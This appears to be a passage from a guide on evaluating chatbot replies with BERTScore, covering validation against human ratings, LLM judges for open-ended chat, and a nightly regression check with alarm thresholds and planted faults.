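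*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) gives some evidence that BERTScore agrees with human preference, based on replies to hotel reviews. Its system scored 17.0 per cent higher than the best alternative on rescaled BERTScore, and people preferred its replies 71.8 per cent of the time. But this is one comparison, and training on human replies teaches a model to write like the references, which could raise its score even if the replies are no better.

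After launch, developers can also check BERTScore against customer data. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) recommends tracking customer satisfaction right after each conversation and the share of problems solved without staff. If both fall while BERTScore rises, the developer should stop relying on the score.

### Open-ended chat

An LLM judge that reads the whole conversation is a better starting point than embedding scores for evaluating chatbot responses. BERTScore can still measure how closely a chatbot's replies resemble people's.

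The judge does not need reference replies. To test BERTScore fairly, the developer should collect at least five per context from different writers, score the chatbot's response against each one, and keep the highest score.

**Validation sample.** Three people could rate three chatbots' replies to each of 100 contexts, for a total of 300 responses. They should see the conversation but not the references, and rate qualities such as coherence and empathy separately, because a single overall rating could hide the kind of failure that *StoryMI* found. The developer then subtracts each context's average from the scores and ratings, so that easy contexts don't inflate the correlation between the two.

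A correlation above zero with human ratings is not enough to justify using a scoring method. With 300 independent responses, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.09 to 0.31, so it is almost certainly real but of little use for choosing between two replies. A better test is how often the method picks the reply that people preferred. If BERTScore does no better than always picking the longer reply, it should be dropped from the comparison. The same test should apply to the judge for each quality, and human raters should take over any quality on which it fails.

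### A nightly check for unintended changes

Developers often change a chatbot's software without meaning to change what it says. A nightly test can send the same 500 messages to the new version and compare its responses with those of the last approved version. Embedding scores suit this test because they measure how similar two responses are. The one-to-many problem doesn't matter here, because the developer wants to know when a response has changed, even if the new one is also good.

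A suitable metric here is BERTScore F1 with the encoder and settings fixed, plus exact checks for changed numbers and names. Cost matters more than in the other two cases. At *MedHELM*'s prices, judging one model every night would cost over $280,000 a year, although a smaller test with a cheaper judge would cost far less.

The references are the approved version's own responses. Chatbots often choose their words partly at random, so the developer should run the approved version several times and measure how much its responses vary. Suppose its nightly average F1 against the saved responses has a mean of 0.620 and a standard deviation of 0.004. An alarm set three standard deviations below the mean, at 0.608, would go off by chance about once every two years if the variation follows a normal curve.

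The average can miss a serious fault that affects few responses. If five of the 500 responses each lose 0.40, the average falls by only 0.004, which is well within normal variation. The program should also compare each response with its own usual range and list those that fall outside it.

To validate the scores, the developer can plant about 20 faults, such as deleting a paragraph of the chatbot's instructions or changing a price, and make about 20 harmless changes. People should also read 50 of the responses that the program flags and 50 that it doesn't.

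An embedding-score check fails if planted faults shift the scores no more than normal variation does, or if false alarms are so common that nobody reads them. Either could happen with a chatbot whose wording varies a lot from run to run. Turning off random word choice during the test may fix this.

A fall in the score means only that the responses have changed, and the new ones may be better. A person or an LLM judge can compare the old and new versions of the flagged responses. If the program flags 20 of 500 responses, the judge has to read only those 20.
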